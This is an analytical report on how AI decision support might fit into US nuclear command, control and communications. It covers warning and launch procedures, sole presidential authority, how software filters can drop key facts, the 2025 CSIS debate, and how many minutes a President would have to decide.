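# AI Decision Support in Nuclear Command and Control: What It Could Do for a President and How Strategic Objectives Should Set Its Role

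## What must nuclear command and control give a President?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a leader learns of a nuclear threat, consults advisers and gives orders to nuclear forces. In the United States, it connects the President to bombers, ballistic missile submarines, and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Much of this equipment dates from the Cold War, and the Department of Defense is replacing many parts of it. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

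Commanders want artificial intelligence (AI) in the new system. When General Anthony Cotton led US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces and their command system, he said STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Whether that is a good idea depends largely on which tasks the AI would do.

The Department of Defense, in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), named five essential functions:

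- Detection, warning and attack characterisation: spotting a launch, raising the alert, and working out who has fired what at whom.
- Adaptive nuclear planning: changing strike plans, or writing new ones, as events unfold.
- Decision-making conferencing: putting the President in touch with the people who can advise.
- Receiving and executing presidential orders: getting a valid order to the crews, who then act on it.
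- Enabling the management and direction of forces: keeping weapons and crews ready, and moving them when needed.

This is still the latest wording from a posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he had no plans for a new one (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). The department is instead carrying out a "nuclear strategy review" to assess what forces it needs (Liang, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, 2026).

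*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, uses a different Pentagon list. It begins with "situation monitoring", which covers field commanders' assessments, classified intelligence and open sources as well as sensor data. This description is probably more useful for thinking about AI, because a missile's track is a small part of what a President would want to know. *Updating Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication*, a 2024 commentary by Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives some questions a President would be likely to ask. Did the adversary's leaders authorise the attack? What is happening in the conventional war? What are the allies saying? How do I know that what you are telling me is accurate?

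### From a sensor report to a launch

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs what would happen if a country fired ballistic missiles at the United States. It is based on public documents and interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, to STRATCOM in Omaha, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Large ground radars can start to track the missiles roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles came from.

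Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders what they see and how confident they are that it is an attack. The system's basic safeguard is "dual phenomenology". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means using two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as a radar and an infrared satellite, so a flaw in one kind of sensor should not be enough to produce a confident warning. Intelligence and context also matter. The same report is more likely to reach the President if the United States is already in a crisis with the country concerned.

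Duty officers on a conference call first bring in advisers to confirm the warning, then more senior people, and eventually the Secretary of Defense or the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who may ask the President to join. In a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge of the Pentagon command center would probably skip the intermediate stages. As soon as the President wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the Pentagon center convenes a more formal "nuclear decision conference", where the STRATCOM commander would probably brief the options.

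Most of those options already exist because planning began years earlier, with a President's guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The Secretary of Defense and the Chairman turn that guidance into more detailed instructions. STRATCOM and the regional commands then nominate and vet targets, as the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes. Planners match weapons to the targets, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The approved options go into the "black book", which travels with the President in a briefcase called the football. After Jimmy Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense to use in a hurry, officials cut them down to a short list that one former military aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu.

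The President's nuclear options are changing. In August 2026, Colby said the Pentagon was conducting a review of its nuclear employment guidance that it will not release to the public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). He said he was more worried about a regional war in which someone uses a few nuclear weapons than about a mass attack on the United States.

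A President who dislikes every option in the book can wait or ask STRATCOM for a new one. Knight-Boyle reports that planners can build an option with a few weapons fairly quickly, but in a crisis they would not have time to design a strike with hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives. Lawyers and planners at STRATCOM, in the Secretary's office and on the Joint Staff would still review any new plan, but on a shortened schedule.

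Once the President has chosen, the remaining steps are quick and almost mechanical. The President reads out a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", to prove their identity; the code does not unlock anything. The Pentagon center turns the choice into an emergency action message, an encrypted order reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that crews need. Sending it could take a minute. Crews open their safes and compare the codes in the message with codes on sealed cards. ICBMs could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives, and submarines would be ready to fire in about fifteen minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

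### Who decides, and who may advise

Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. This power, which specialists call sole authority, goes back to the Truman administration, and the Pentagon restated it in 2024. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service write in a paper on launch authority that the President needs nobody's agreement, and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. When he was Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Mark Milley described himself as part of the "chain of communication" and outside the "chain of command" for a launch. He would help authenticate the order and make sure the President understood what it meant.

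The President can therefore decide without advisers. The Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the STRATCOM commander would normally join the call, and the President may consult allies, but any of these people might be out of reach and the President may ignore all of them. Officers must, however, refuse an illegal order, and a strike has to meet the tests of necessity, proportionality and distinction (between military targets and civilians). The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

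How much advice a President can get also depends on who starts the conversation. In testimony that Knight-Boyle quotes, the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished cases in which the military wakes up the President from cases in which the President wakes up the military. An incoming attack could leave only minutes for a decision. That deadline doesn't exist if the President raises the subject with no attack under way, and Kehler said he would have begun by asking why they were having the conversation.

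Because no committee votes and no second official has to be persuaded, the information that reaches the President is unusually important. If the information on the call is wrong or one-sided, the only remaining check is for someone on the line to notice and speak up.

### Always and never

NC3 must meet what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch the President orders, whatever has happened to the network, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the President's authority.

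It is fairly easy to ensure that an authorised launch can be carried out, or to prevent an unauthorised one, if you give up the other goal. If many officers in many places hold launch codes, no enemy can prevent retaliation by killing the leadership, but any of those officers might start a war. Adding locks and requiring more people to consent makes an unauthorised launch harder, but it also makes an authorised one harder when half of those people are dead.

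The United States has moved along this line towards tighter central control. Knight-Boyle notes that from the 1960s until 1992 the commander of NORAD appears to have held advance permission to use low-yield nuclear weapons in defence of US or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Submarine crews kept the technical ability to launch after losing contact with those leaders until 1997, when the Pentagon finished installing coded controls on their missiles. Kehler said the United States gave up such arrangements because "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made it possible to give them up.

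The same compromise appears in small design choices. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 ICBMs, and a launch needs "votes" from two of the crews. No crew can launch the missiles alone, but two crews still can if the other three are killed or refuse. Requiring one vote would favour "always" and requiring five would favour "never", so no threshold maximises both.

AI involves the same tradeoff. A warning system tuned to miss nothing will tend to raise more false alarms, while alerts issued only at near certainty may come too late to be useful.

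### The everyday layer and the thin line

NC3 also has to work both in ordinary conditions and after a nuclear attack. A CSIS brief describes a "thick line", the equipment for day-to-day operations and crises, and a "thin line" meant to be secure and survive an attack. Day to day, the fixed command centers in the Pentagon and Omaha rely on satellites, radars, telephone lines and undersea cables, some of them commercial. A nuclear attack could destroy much of this infrastructure. The thin line should still function amid electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can disable electronics.

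The military has built some equipment to survive, including hardened communications satellites and two kinds of aircraft. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, serves as a flying command center for the President and the Secretary of Defense. The E-6B relays orders to submarines and can launch ICBMs itself if the crews on the ground cannot. Public accounts disagree on some details. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one E-4B is always in the air, while Knight-Boyle writes that one is always ready to take off within minutes. Cortino and Murphy add that experts often question whether the communications links built to survive would do so.

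AI that filters and summarises information would seem to belong mainly to the thick line. A launch order of 150 characters can be sent over a very poor connection, but a continuously updated summary of a regional war, which software assembles from thousands of reports, cannot. CSIS accordingly lists more bandwidth among the needs of modernisation. A President who had come to rely on such AI could lose it when it was needed most.

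### Kinds of AI, and kinds of use

"AI" in this debate covers kinds of software that work and fail in different ways. Rule-based software follows instructions written by a programmer, such as to raise the alert if two different types of sensor detect a launch within a set number of seconds. Engineers can read and check the rule, but it is of little help in a situation that nobody foresaw. Warning and air defense have used such software since the 1950s, when the SAGE system linked early warning to the centers that controlled interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles, over one of the first computer networks.

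Machine learning means programming a computer by fitting a model to data. For example, engineers might give a model thousands of labelled satellite images, some of rocket plumes and some of sunlight on clouds. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The model may detect patterns that programmers could not have put into words, but it contains no readable rule for them to inspect. Its accuracy on past examples is also weak evidence that it will correctly classify an event that resembles none of them.

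A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on huge amounts of text. It can summarise intelligence reports, answer questions about them and draft courses of action, but its prose is just as fluent when the content is wrong. "AI in NC3" could mean an image classifier at a satellite ground station or a chatbot that helps planners in Omaha, and one can learn very little about the chatbot from testing the classifier.

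How people use the software matters at least as much as how it works. Decision support is any system that selects, combines, summarises or interprets information, or proposes options, for a human who decides. The black book, a paper document, is decision support by that definition. In automated launch, a machine issues or carries out the order with no person deciding at the time. Very simple software could do that, and even the most advanced language model could be limited to writing summaries.

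Hardly anyone proposes automated launch for the United States. CSIS cites two writers, Lowther and McGiffin, whose proposals include potentially preprogramming a response in case an attack incapacitates the leadership. Cotton said that "we should never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", and official US policy keeps a human in the loop. In 2022, however, the Department of Defense listed "advanced decision support technology" among its planned NC3 improvements.

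People already do the selecting that such technology would take over. A warning officer judges whether a signal is worth reporting, and a duty officer judges when to wake the President. Planners long ago chose what went into the black book, and whoever shortened it for Carter chose what to leave out. Software could do much of this while humans still give every order and turn every key. A promise that humans will decide on nuclear use therefore leaves open the main question of who or what decides which information and options reach the President. In the CSIS commentary, which Lockheed Martin Space funded, Williams argues that the role of AI should follow from strategic objectives and the threat environment.

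## Which tasks would AI take on, and why do its advocates want it?

Williams's claim is hard to assess without knowing what the AI would do. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, go through the US system part by part and suggest where AI might fit. Much of the system is secret, and they admit they had to infer some of it. Their account is a good guide to the kinds of task involved, but it can't reliably show what any particular computer is doing today.

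### From the sensor to the President

Sensors produce far more data than people could look at, so AI's first task is to recognise objects in it. In infrared satellite data, software has to separate rocket engines from fires and sunlit clouds. When a radar tracks a missile later in its flight, other software has to separate the warhead from decoys and debris. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) adds image classifiers that search satellite pictures for mobile missile launchers. The software takes in pixels or radar returns and outputs a label, often with a score for how well the object fits it. It discards whatever it labels as background, which is nearly everything. An analyst can check a label against the original picture if someone has kept it and there is time, but nobody will check the thousands of pictures in which the software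 found nothing.

Computing a missile's flight path is mostly physics. Software uses measurements of position and speed to work out where and when the missile will land. According to Saltini and colleagues, existing systems do this as soon as sensors report a launch. There is little reason to have an officer do it by hand. Tracking software usually ignores measurements that fall too far from the expected path. This removes a lot of noise, but it can also discard real measurements of a missile that manoeuvres in flight. Operators can check the result with another radar or by waiting a minute for more measurements. A flight path does not show what is in the warhead or who ordered the launch.

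Merging reports, or data fusion, means working out which reports describe the same thing. For example, a satellite may detect heat over a missile field and a radar may find a track some minutes later. Software then judges whether both belong to one missile. A mistake can make an attack look larger or smaller than it is. NORAD's Pathfinder system combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Mishra and Reiner write that these data used to be kept in separate systems, so NORAD did not have a complete view of what the sensors detected.

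Merging sensor data tends to hide disagreement between sensors. If two sensors place an object in different positions, the display may show a single dot in between. Warning officers can go back to the individual sensors, and the rule that two independent sensors must agree depends on their being able to. If a model has already blended satellite and radar data, two matching indicators may both come from the same judgement.

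Intelligence is messier than sensor data. It consists of intercepted messages, diplomatic cables, analysts' reports and news. Mishra and Reiner describe language software that scans this material for signs of rising tension or a change in a state's nuclear alert level. The output is a ranked list or a few paragraphs, and it has to leave out almost everything because the reader has only minutes. Analysts who know the original documents could check the result, but the President and most of the others on the call could not.

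The software that drafts options would take in the President's objective, the state of US forces and a database of targets, and produce possible strikes with their expected consequences. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to rank targets by threat, importance and location, and to revise the ranking as new intelligence arrives. Low-scoring options would be dropped, and the scoring would leave out any aim that nobody wrote into it, such as leaving someone alive on the other side with the authority to stop the war. The lawyers and planners who review new strike plans today could also review these options. They would probably notice an illegal option on the list, but they would find it much harder to notice that a better option was missing.

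Planners can also use AI to rehearse a war plan. They enter the plan and a model of both sides' forces, and the simulation returns a range of ways the war could go. The results don't account for anything the modellers left out, which may well include how the adversary really thinks. But this work happens in peacetime, so critics can spend months debating the results.

AI could also route the President's orders to the forces. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman, who directs plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, tells a 2025 Air & Space Forces Association audience that AI should pick the fastest and most secure route for a message. The software would use reports on the condition of each link to select one route and reject the rest. Neuman argues that signals will be going "in 100 different directions",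 some of them compromised, and that a person could not tell which. This implies that the operator could not check the software's choice. Crews would still compare the codes in the message with their sealed cards, so a bad route could delay or lose an order but should not allow a forged one to pass.

Some of the proposed tasks are more routine. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the same audience that AI could analyze past failures to predict which equipment needs maintenance. A technician can check such a prediction by inspecting the part. Rose said AI could also look for trends in cybersecurity data.

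These tasks differ most in whether they have a clear right answer. Analysts can check a predicted impact point against where the missile lands, but two experienced analysts could disagree at length about whether a one-page summary of a crisis is fair.

### How a filter loses a fact

Most of these jobs involve leaving things out, and software usually does it with a threshold, a ranking or a summary.

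According to Saltini and colleagues, the US warning system already generates alerts automatically when data exceed preset thresholds. Suppose a model scores every event from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles a missile launch, and the system alerts an officer at 0.9 or above. The officer gets no alert for an event that scores 0.89. Whoever sets the threshold decides whether to risk more false alarms or more missed launches, perhaps years in advance and with some other crisis in mind.

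Ranking can hide an important report by placing it too low for anyone to see. Suppose 4,000 reports arrive in an hour and the screen has room for ten. The software scores each report on its source's record, how recent it is, and how closely it resembles reports that analysts found useful before. An embassy contact with no track record reports that a missile commander fired without permission from his capital. Williams thinks one of the questions a President would ask is whether the adversary's leaders authorised the attack, and this report would be an excellent reason to wait. But because its source is unproven and it resembles nothing in the archive, the software ranks it 300th, so it stays in the system but never appears on the screen.

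Summaries are the hardest to check because they read as though they were complete. If there are three reports that missile units have left their bases and a fourth that the same units leave for an exercise every October, the summary "Multiple sources report that missile units have dispersed" is true but omits the exercise, the most important fact in the file. A summary can also drop words like "possibly", or fail to mention that two of the three sources were repeating the third. An engineer can check a threshold by looking up the number and searching the log for rejected events, and an analyst can check a ranking by scrolling down, but checking a summary requires reading the original reports, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

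The losses add up when one filter feeds another. If four stages each keep 95% of the important facts, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 81% of those facts reach the end (0.95⁴). If all four have the same blind spot, more of the facts reach the end, but one kind never gets through. That might be worse, since an adversary who discovered the blind spot could exploit it.

The people who now do this selection also miss important facts. Software has an advantage here because engineers can rerun it on old data and count what it missed. But they can do so only if someone has marked which facts mattered, and there have been few nuclear crises to provide examples.

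### The case for more AI

The strongest part of the advocates' case, it seems to me, is the answer that General Cotton, the former STRATCOM commander, gave to worries about filters. At CSIS in November 2024, he said STRATCOM needed AI to save "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor". If it could not use AI for planning and efficiency, he said, it might as well move out of its headquarters and into a building with rotary phones.

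If a model misses something in data that no person would have looked at, nobody is worse off than before. Cotton's argument is weaker when the model replaces a person who did read the reports, because that person might have caught what the model missed.

Advocates also hope to gain time. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), Cotton says AI can give leaders more "decision space". Sarah Mineiro, who runs a company called Tanagra Enterprises, explained how this would work in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held on 24 January 2025. She was speaking for the motion that the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in NC3. An ICBM arrives roughly 25 to 30 minutes after launch, and nothing the defender does will slow it down. Officers must spend some of that time processing data, identifying the attack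 and plotting flight paths. If machines cut three minutes from that work, the President has three more minutes to think. (How often a President would really face such a deadline is another matter.)

Cotton also wanted to save time on planning. He said at CSIS that if a President asked for something new, he would rather promise options in "a couple of minutes" than in "a couple of hours". He gave getting through surveillance reports faster and knowing the status of his own forces as modest examples of how AI could help. He said he did not want the WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

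Chris Andrews, a National Defense University fellow who questioned both debaters, argued that AI could help prevent human error. Mineiro's opponent, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, had listed nuclear mishaps as evidence that the military could not be trusted with AI. In 2007, for example, the Air Force flew six nuclear missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana and lost track of them for 36 hours. Andrews thought this example supported using AI, because an automated alert to confirm where the nuclear weapons were would have been a useful reminder before take-off.

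Scharre agreed that simple checks like this could help, but he objected to systems so complex that their operators do not understand them. Andrews's point applies well to tasks like keeping track of warheads, where there is a definite right answer and people get it wrong through inattention. It applies less well to software that interprets an adversary's behaviour, because nobody has shown that the software would make fewer mistakes than people do.

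Mineiro also wanted AI for modelling, war games, exercises and planning what forces to buy. The government already invests heavily in supercomputers to model the effects of nuclear weapons, and better rehearsal could help planners and crews prepare. Scharre discussed this use only briefly. It is probably the easiest to defend, since a mistake in an exercise does little harm beyond the lost time.

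Her other argument, that AI is already everywhere in NC3, from the design of computer chips to the processing of missile-warning signals, is less persuasive. Scharre did not object to using AI to design chips or fly planes, but he put those uses in a different category from decisions about nuclear use and the information that feeds them. A long record with rule-based launch detection is also little evidence of how a language model would perform.

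Admiral Richard Correll, who now leads STRATCOM, puts more weight on competition. At an intelligence conference in August 2026, he said the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly would have "a profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He wants AI to flag signs of change long before a human analyst could, and to give senior leaders decision-support and wargaming tools. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) also reports that he warned adversaries could use AI to produce convincing disinformation and to support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines".

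If Correll is right about the disinformation, American leaders will need help sorting real reports from forged ones, and people may be too slow to do it alone. But the software will process the forgeries too, and an adversary who knows roughly how it ranks reports has a reason to write forgeries that rank highly.

### Where the two debaters ended up

Mineiro opened by endorsing AI "across just about the entire NC3 system", which she admitted was a little exaggerated for the debate. At first she excluded only the automated release of nuclear weapons. Later she said she did not expect generative AI, the kind that produces new text or plans, to help write the US response to an attack, and that it could not replace "actual rigorous planning". In her closing remarks, she said AI becomes "less effective and less appropriate" as the work gets closer to a decision on a counterstrike.

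Her position differs from that of other advocates. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to generate and re-rank strike options in real time. Cotton wanted new options within minutes but did not say what software would produce them. Mineiro's limits would allow a faster search through existing plans but not a language model that drafts new strikes.

Mineiro said that a human makes the decision and is accountable for it. But when Williams, who was chairing, asked whether one could always trace who was responsible if AI had supplied some of the information and something went wrong, she also conceded that one could not.

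Scharre mainly objected that AI is too unreliable for work with no tolerance for failure, but he also answered the argument about time. Suppose an algorithm predicts an attack minutes before the usual sensors could confirm one. The President's advisers gain those minutes if they trust the prediction. If they don't know whether to trust it, they have to argue about the algorithm as well as the adversary, which Scharre worried would only add "more noise into the mix".

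Scharre's reply to Mineiro's argument about minutes is stronger for prediction than for calculation. Officers have long relied on computers to calculate flight paths, and nobody is likely to hold up a conference call to debate the method. The people on the call are more likely to debate a forecast that an attack is coming, because they would have no quick way to check it and little experience of how often such forecasts are right.

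Scharre and Mineiro were closer by the end than the motion suggested. Both said that machines should do what machines do best. Scharre thought that meant tasks with plenty of data and a clear measure of success, such as finding and tracking mobile missile launchers. He said that using AI to predict a surprise attack would be a "terrible application" because the data don't exist and the right answer would depend heavily on context. Mineiro wanted AI concentrated in the earlier work of planning, identification and characterisation. Much of their remaining disagreement concerned characterisation, or working out what kind of attack is under way, which is partly a calculation and partly a judgement about an event that nobody has seen before.

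Correll's proposal to flag early signs of change could involve either the kind of recognition Scharre accepted or the prediction he rejected. Software is doing recognition when it detects that a launcher has left its garrison, but it is making a prediction if it infers from a dozen such changes that an attack is likely.

### What is in use, and what is still a plan

Most publicly known automation is old or narrow. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the technology that now detects and tracks possible launches as semi-automated. Mishra and Reiner write that missile warning relies on rule-based software and that human operators validate its findings. They add that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can predict and verify. Pathfinder is newer. Saltini and colleagues also list software that tracks the readiness of nuclear forces,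 presents options to leaders in command centers, and composes the launch message once a human has decided.

Much of what Cotton described was still a plan. In October 2024 he said STRATCOM was "developing" AI-enabled decision-support tools. It first had to bring its data together, and he said in Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) that it had "a long way to go", with incompatible formats and slow timelines holding up the work. In its 2025 statement to Congress, STRATCOM asked for data scientists and described opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear architecture. Neuman was likewise describing how he would "envision" message routing.

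Correll's speeches in 2026 suggest that the gap has not closed. In early August he told STRATCOM's symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI while it replaced its missiles, submarines and bombers (Salem, 2026, in *STRATCOM*). Later that month he said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in integrating and deploying new technology, with intelligence data still stuck inside individual agencies and commands. In November 2026 Agahi was still writing about what advances in AI "could" do for how warning information is processed, verified and presented.

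The public does not know whether language models already summarise intelligence for nuclear commanders or help to draft strike options. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI is under way. They may well be right, but their evidence is thin. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories, but those laboratories research weapons and do not run the command system. They also expect the next version of a Navy data link to include AI. That may well be true too, though they acknowledge that the contractor's description does not mention it.

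Revisiting their article from two years earlier, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, except for work on cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

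*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in The New Republic, is much more alarming. It draws on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements to argue that the AI used against Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. It focuses on "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a missile launch and disable the weapons beforehand. Contracts and commanders' statements are better evidence of what the military wants than of what works or is in service, so Scharre and Depp's judgement seems the safer guide to the Pentagon's priorities.

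AI can still influence nuclear decisions even if its use there is a low priority. Most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, and STRATCOM relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. If the Pentagon adopts AI first for ordinary intelligence work, the results can reach a nuclear conference without anyone having approved a nuclear use of AI. Cotton saw this possibility in 2024, when he called for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Even if the warning system used no language model, a STRATCOM officer could brief the President from a paragraph that a language model wrote elsewhere.

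## How much time would a President have to decide?

Mineiro's argument about time at the CSIS debate assumed that the President would have to decide before an incoming ICBM struck. The strength of that argument for AI depends on how many minutes software could save and how likely a President is to face that situation.

### A mass attack, minute by minute

A ballistic missile fired from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. The President would have only part of this time to decide. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a schedule for a Russian attack in which the President launches U.S. ICBMs in response before Russian warheads destroy them. Blair, an expert on nuclear command, wanted the United States to give up this option,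 so he had a reason to stress how little time there would be.

| Minutes after launch | What happens on Blair's schedule | Could faster software help? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket plumes | No |
| 1–4 | Warning teams assess the data and report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Yes, by up to three minutes |
| 4–9 | Officers alert the President and call the advisers | A little, but people still have to answer |
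| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the President on the threat, the options and the likely deaths | Hardly |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and warning teams confirm the attack | Hardly, because the missiles must first come into view |
| 10–17 | The President deliberates | This is the time to be extended |
| 17–20 | The President gives a choice and proves their identity, and the Pentagon sends the order | Perhaps by a minute or two |
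| 20–22 | Crews check the codes and send launch signals | Only by removing human checks |
| 22–27 | ICBMs leave their silos | No |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate | No |

The President has seven minutes to decide if every chosen ICBM is to launch in time. The first warheads land at minute 27, and it takes ten minutes to get the President briefed and another ten to carry out an order.

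Other estimates are lower or slightly higher. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect a President to have less than ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, estimates "at best 2-3 minutes". Some of the difference probably comes from what each estimate includes. On Blair's schedule, the radars may not confirm the attack until minute 15, so a President who waited for that confirmation could have two minutes left to decide.

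Another article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives a longer maximum of 18 to 28 minutes, but it subtracts only the launch procedures, which take two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarines. The warning crews, the commanders and the President all have to share the remaining time.

### What could faster software add?

The obvious place to save time is between minutes 1 and 4, when people turn satellite data into a statement of confidence. If software did this instantly, the President would have ten minutes instead of seven. The actual gain would be smaller, because officers would still have to review the result, decide whether to believe it and report it. Software might also save a minute or two in formatting and sending the order. On this schedule, perfect software could add about five minutes in total, but one to three seems more realistic.

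A ground radar can't detect a missile until the missile rises above the horizon, and no algorithm can change that. If time saved at the start puts the President on the phone at minute 6 instead of minute 9, the three extra minutes all come before the radars can confirm anything. They would still be useful for finding advisers. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the President asks for their views.

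In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) makes a better argument for AI than speed alone. He writes that if AI made the warning data clearer and more certain, more people could confer for longer. Officers could spend less time arguing about what the sensors had detected. This works only if the added certainty is justified. Hays also reports that some experts worry that automated decision aids at this stage would make miscalculation more likely.

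Much less can be done about an attack from submarines. Suppose the missiles take 15 minutes to reach the silos. On Blair's schedule, the first ICBMs leave five minutes after the President decides, so the decision would have to come by minute 10, just as the briefing ends. Launching all of them would require a decision by minute 5, before the President had heard the options. Saving three minutes at the start would give the President three minutes to decide whether to launch the first few missiles, but it would still be too late to launch them all.

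The silos are far inland, so the real flight might take somewhat longer. Washington is much nearer the sea. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) treats an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying case for decision time.

### Where the deadline comes from

All this arithmetic assumes that the President wants to fire the ICBMs before the enemy can destroy them. This is launch on warning, which many American sources call "launch under attack". (Others use that second name for a launch after the first warheads have landed, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

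The idea of firing on warning is more than fifty years old. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, describes a 1968 Strategic Air Command history suggesting that it was the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at ICBM sites. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the United States adopted this posture in 1979 because officials feared that the country would otherwise be unable to retaliate. Launch times do not seem to have changed much. A 1975 RAND study in the Archive's collection calculated that ICBMs would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a President's decision, which is consistent with Blair's figure of five minutes for the first missiles to leave the ground.

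Only the ICBMs create this deadline. Bombers can take off if there is enough warning, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find. On Blair's schedule, the submarines don't begin firing until minutes 35 to 40, after Russian warheads have started to land. A President who is prepared to lose the ICBMs can therefore wait and still retaliate with submarines.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, nothing requires a President to launch on warning, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that the United States need not rely on doing so. Chambers and colleagues trace this policy through several administrations. Hays adds that Washington deliberately leaves adversaries unsure whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations, or after the whole attack.

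A President might still be afraid to wait, because the attack could cut the links to the submarines or kill everyone entitled to give the order. That fear could create the same pressure to act within minutes, even if the submarines themselves were safe. A command system that people trusted to survive could remove much more of that pressure than saving three minutes at a warning center would.

This is close to what Chambers and colleagues recommended. Congress had asked for a study of ways to give Presidents more time, so they interviewed 33 specialists and ran two table-top exercises at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center. Their list of possible improvements included better tools for presenting information to a President, but the three they considered most important were well-prepared advisers, forces and communications that would survive an attack, and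 better intelligence before and after a strike. They wrote before today's language models existed and might rank the tools higher now, but the reasons for putting survivability first have little to do with software quality.

They also advised keeping the option of a prompt launch, arguing that Russia would be more tempted to attack the ICBMs in their silos if it could be sure of destroying them. Critics reply that the option makes a mistaken launch more likely, and that a President without it would have to wait for better information.

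### Is this the wrong clock?

Williams, who directs CSIS's Project on Nuclear Issues, thinks people pay too much attention to this race. In a late-2024 CSIS commentary, she criticises the widespread belief that a President would have only 10 to 30 minutes to decide on nuclear use. She traces it to the Cold War, when American leaders feared that the Soviet Union would try to disarm them with one massive strike. Some people now use the belief to argue against sole authority, and others to argue for AI. Williams considers such a short deadline "perhaps the least likely scenario", given that adversaries might use a low-yield weapon in a regional war without directly threatening the American homeland.

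The figure of 10 to 30 minutes confuses the missile's flight time with the President's decision time. The missile flies for about thirty minutes, and ten minutes is at the top of the estimates for how much of that time the President would have to decide. In the attack that Williams has in mind, a President would have even less time than the belief she criticises assumes. Her objection is about how likely the attack is, and it doesn't depend on the exact number.

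Lockheed Martin Space, which funded the commentary, makes military satellites, so the commentary's calls for more bandwidth and "constant innovation" warrant some caution. The funding is less of a reason to distrust the commentary's claim about time, since a company that sells missile-warning equipment has little to gain from saying that a sudden missile attack is unlikely.

Williams bases her case on three trends. The first is that Russia, China and North Korea want nuclear weapons mainly for coercion in their own regions. Russia has held nuclear drills and repeatedly mentioned its arsenal during the war in Ukraine, and both Russia and China are building more intermediate-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. If Russia used one with a nuclear warhead on a battlefield, it might arrive within minutes, but the President would not have to decide anything before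 it landed, because the American ICBMs would be in no immediate danger.

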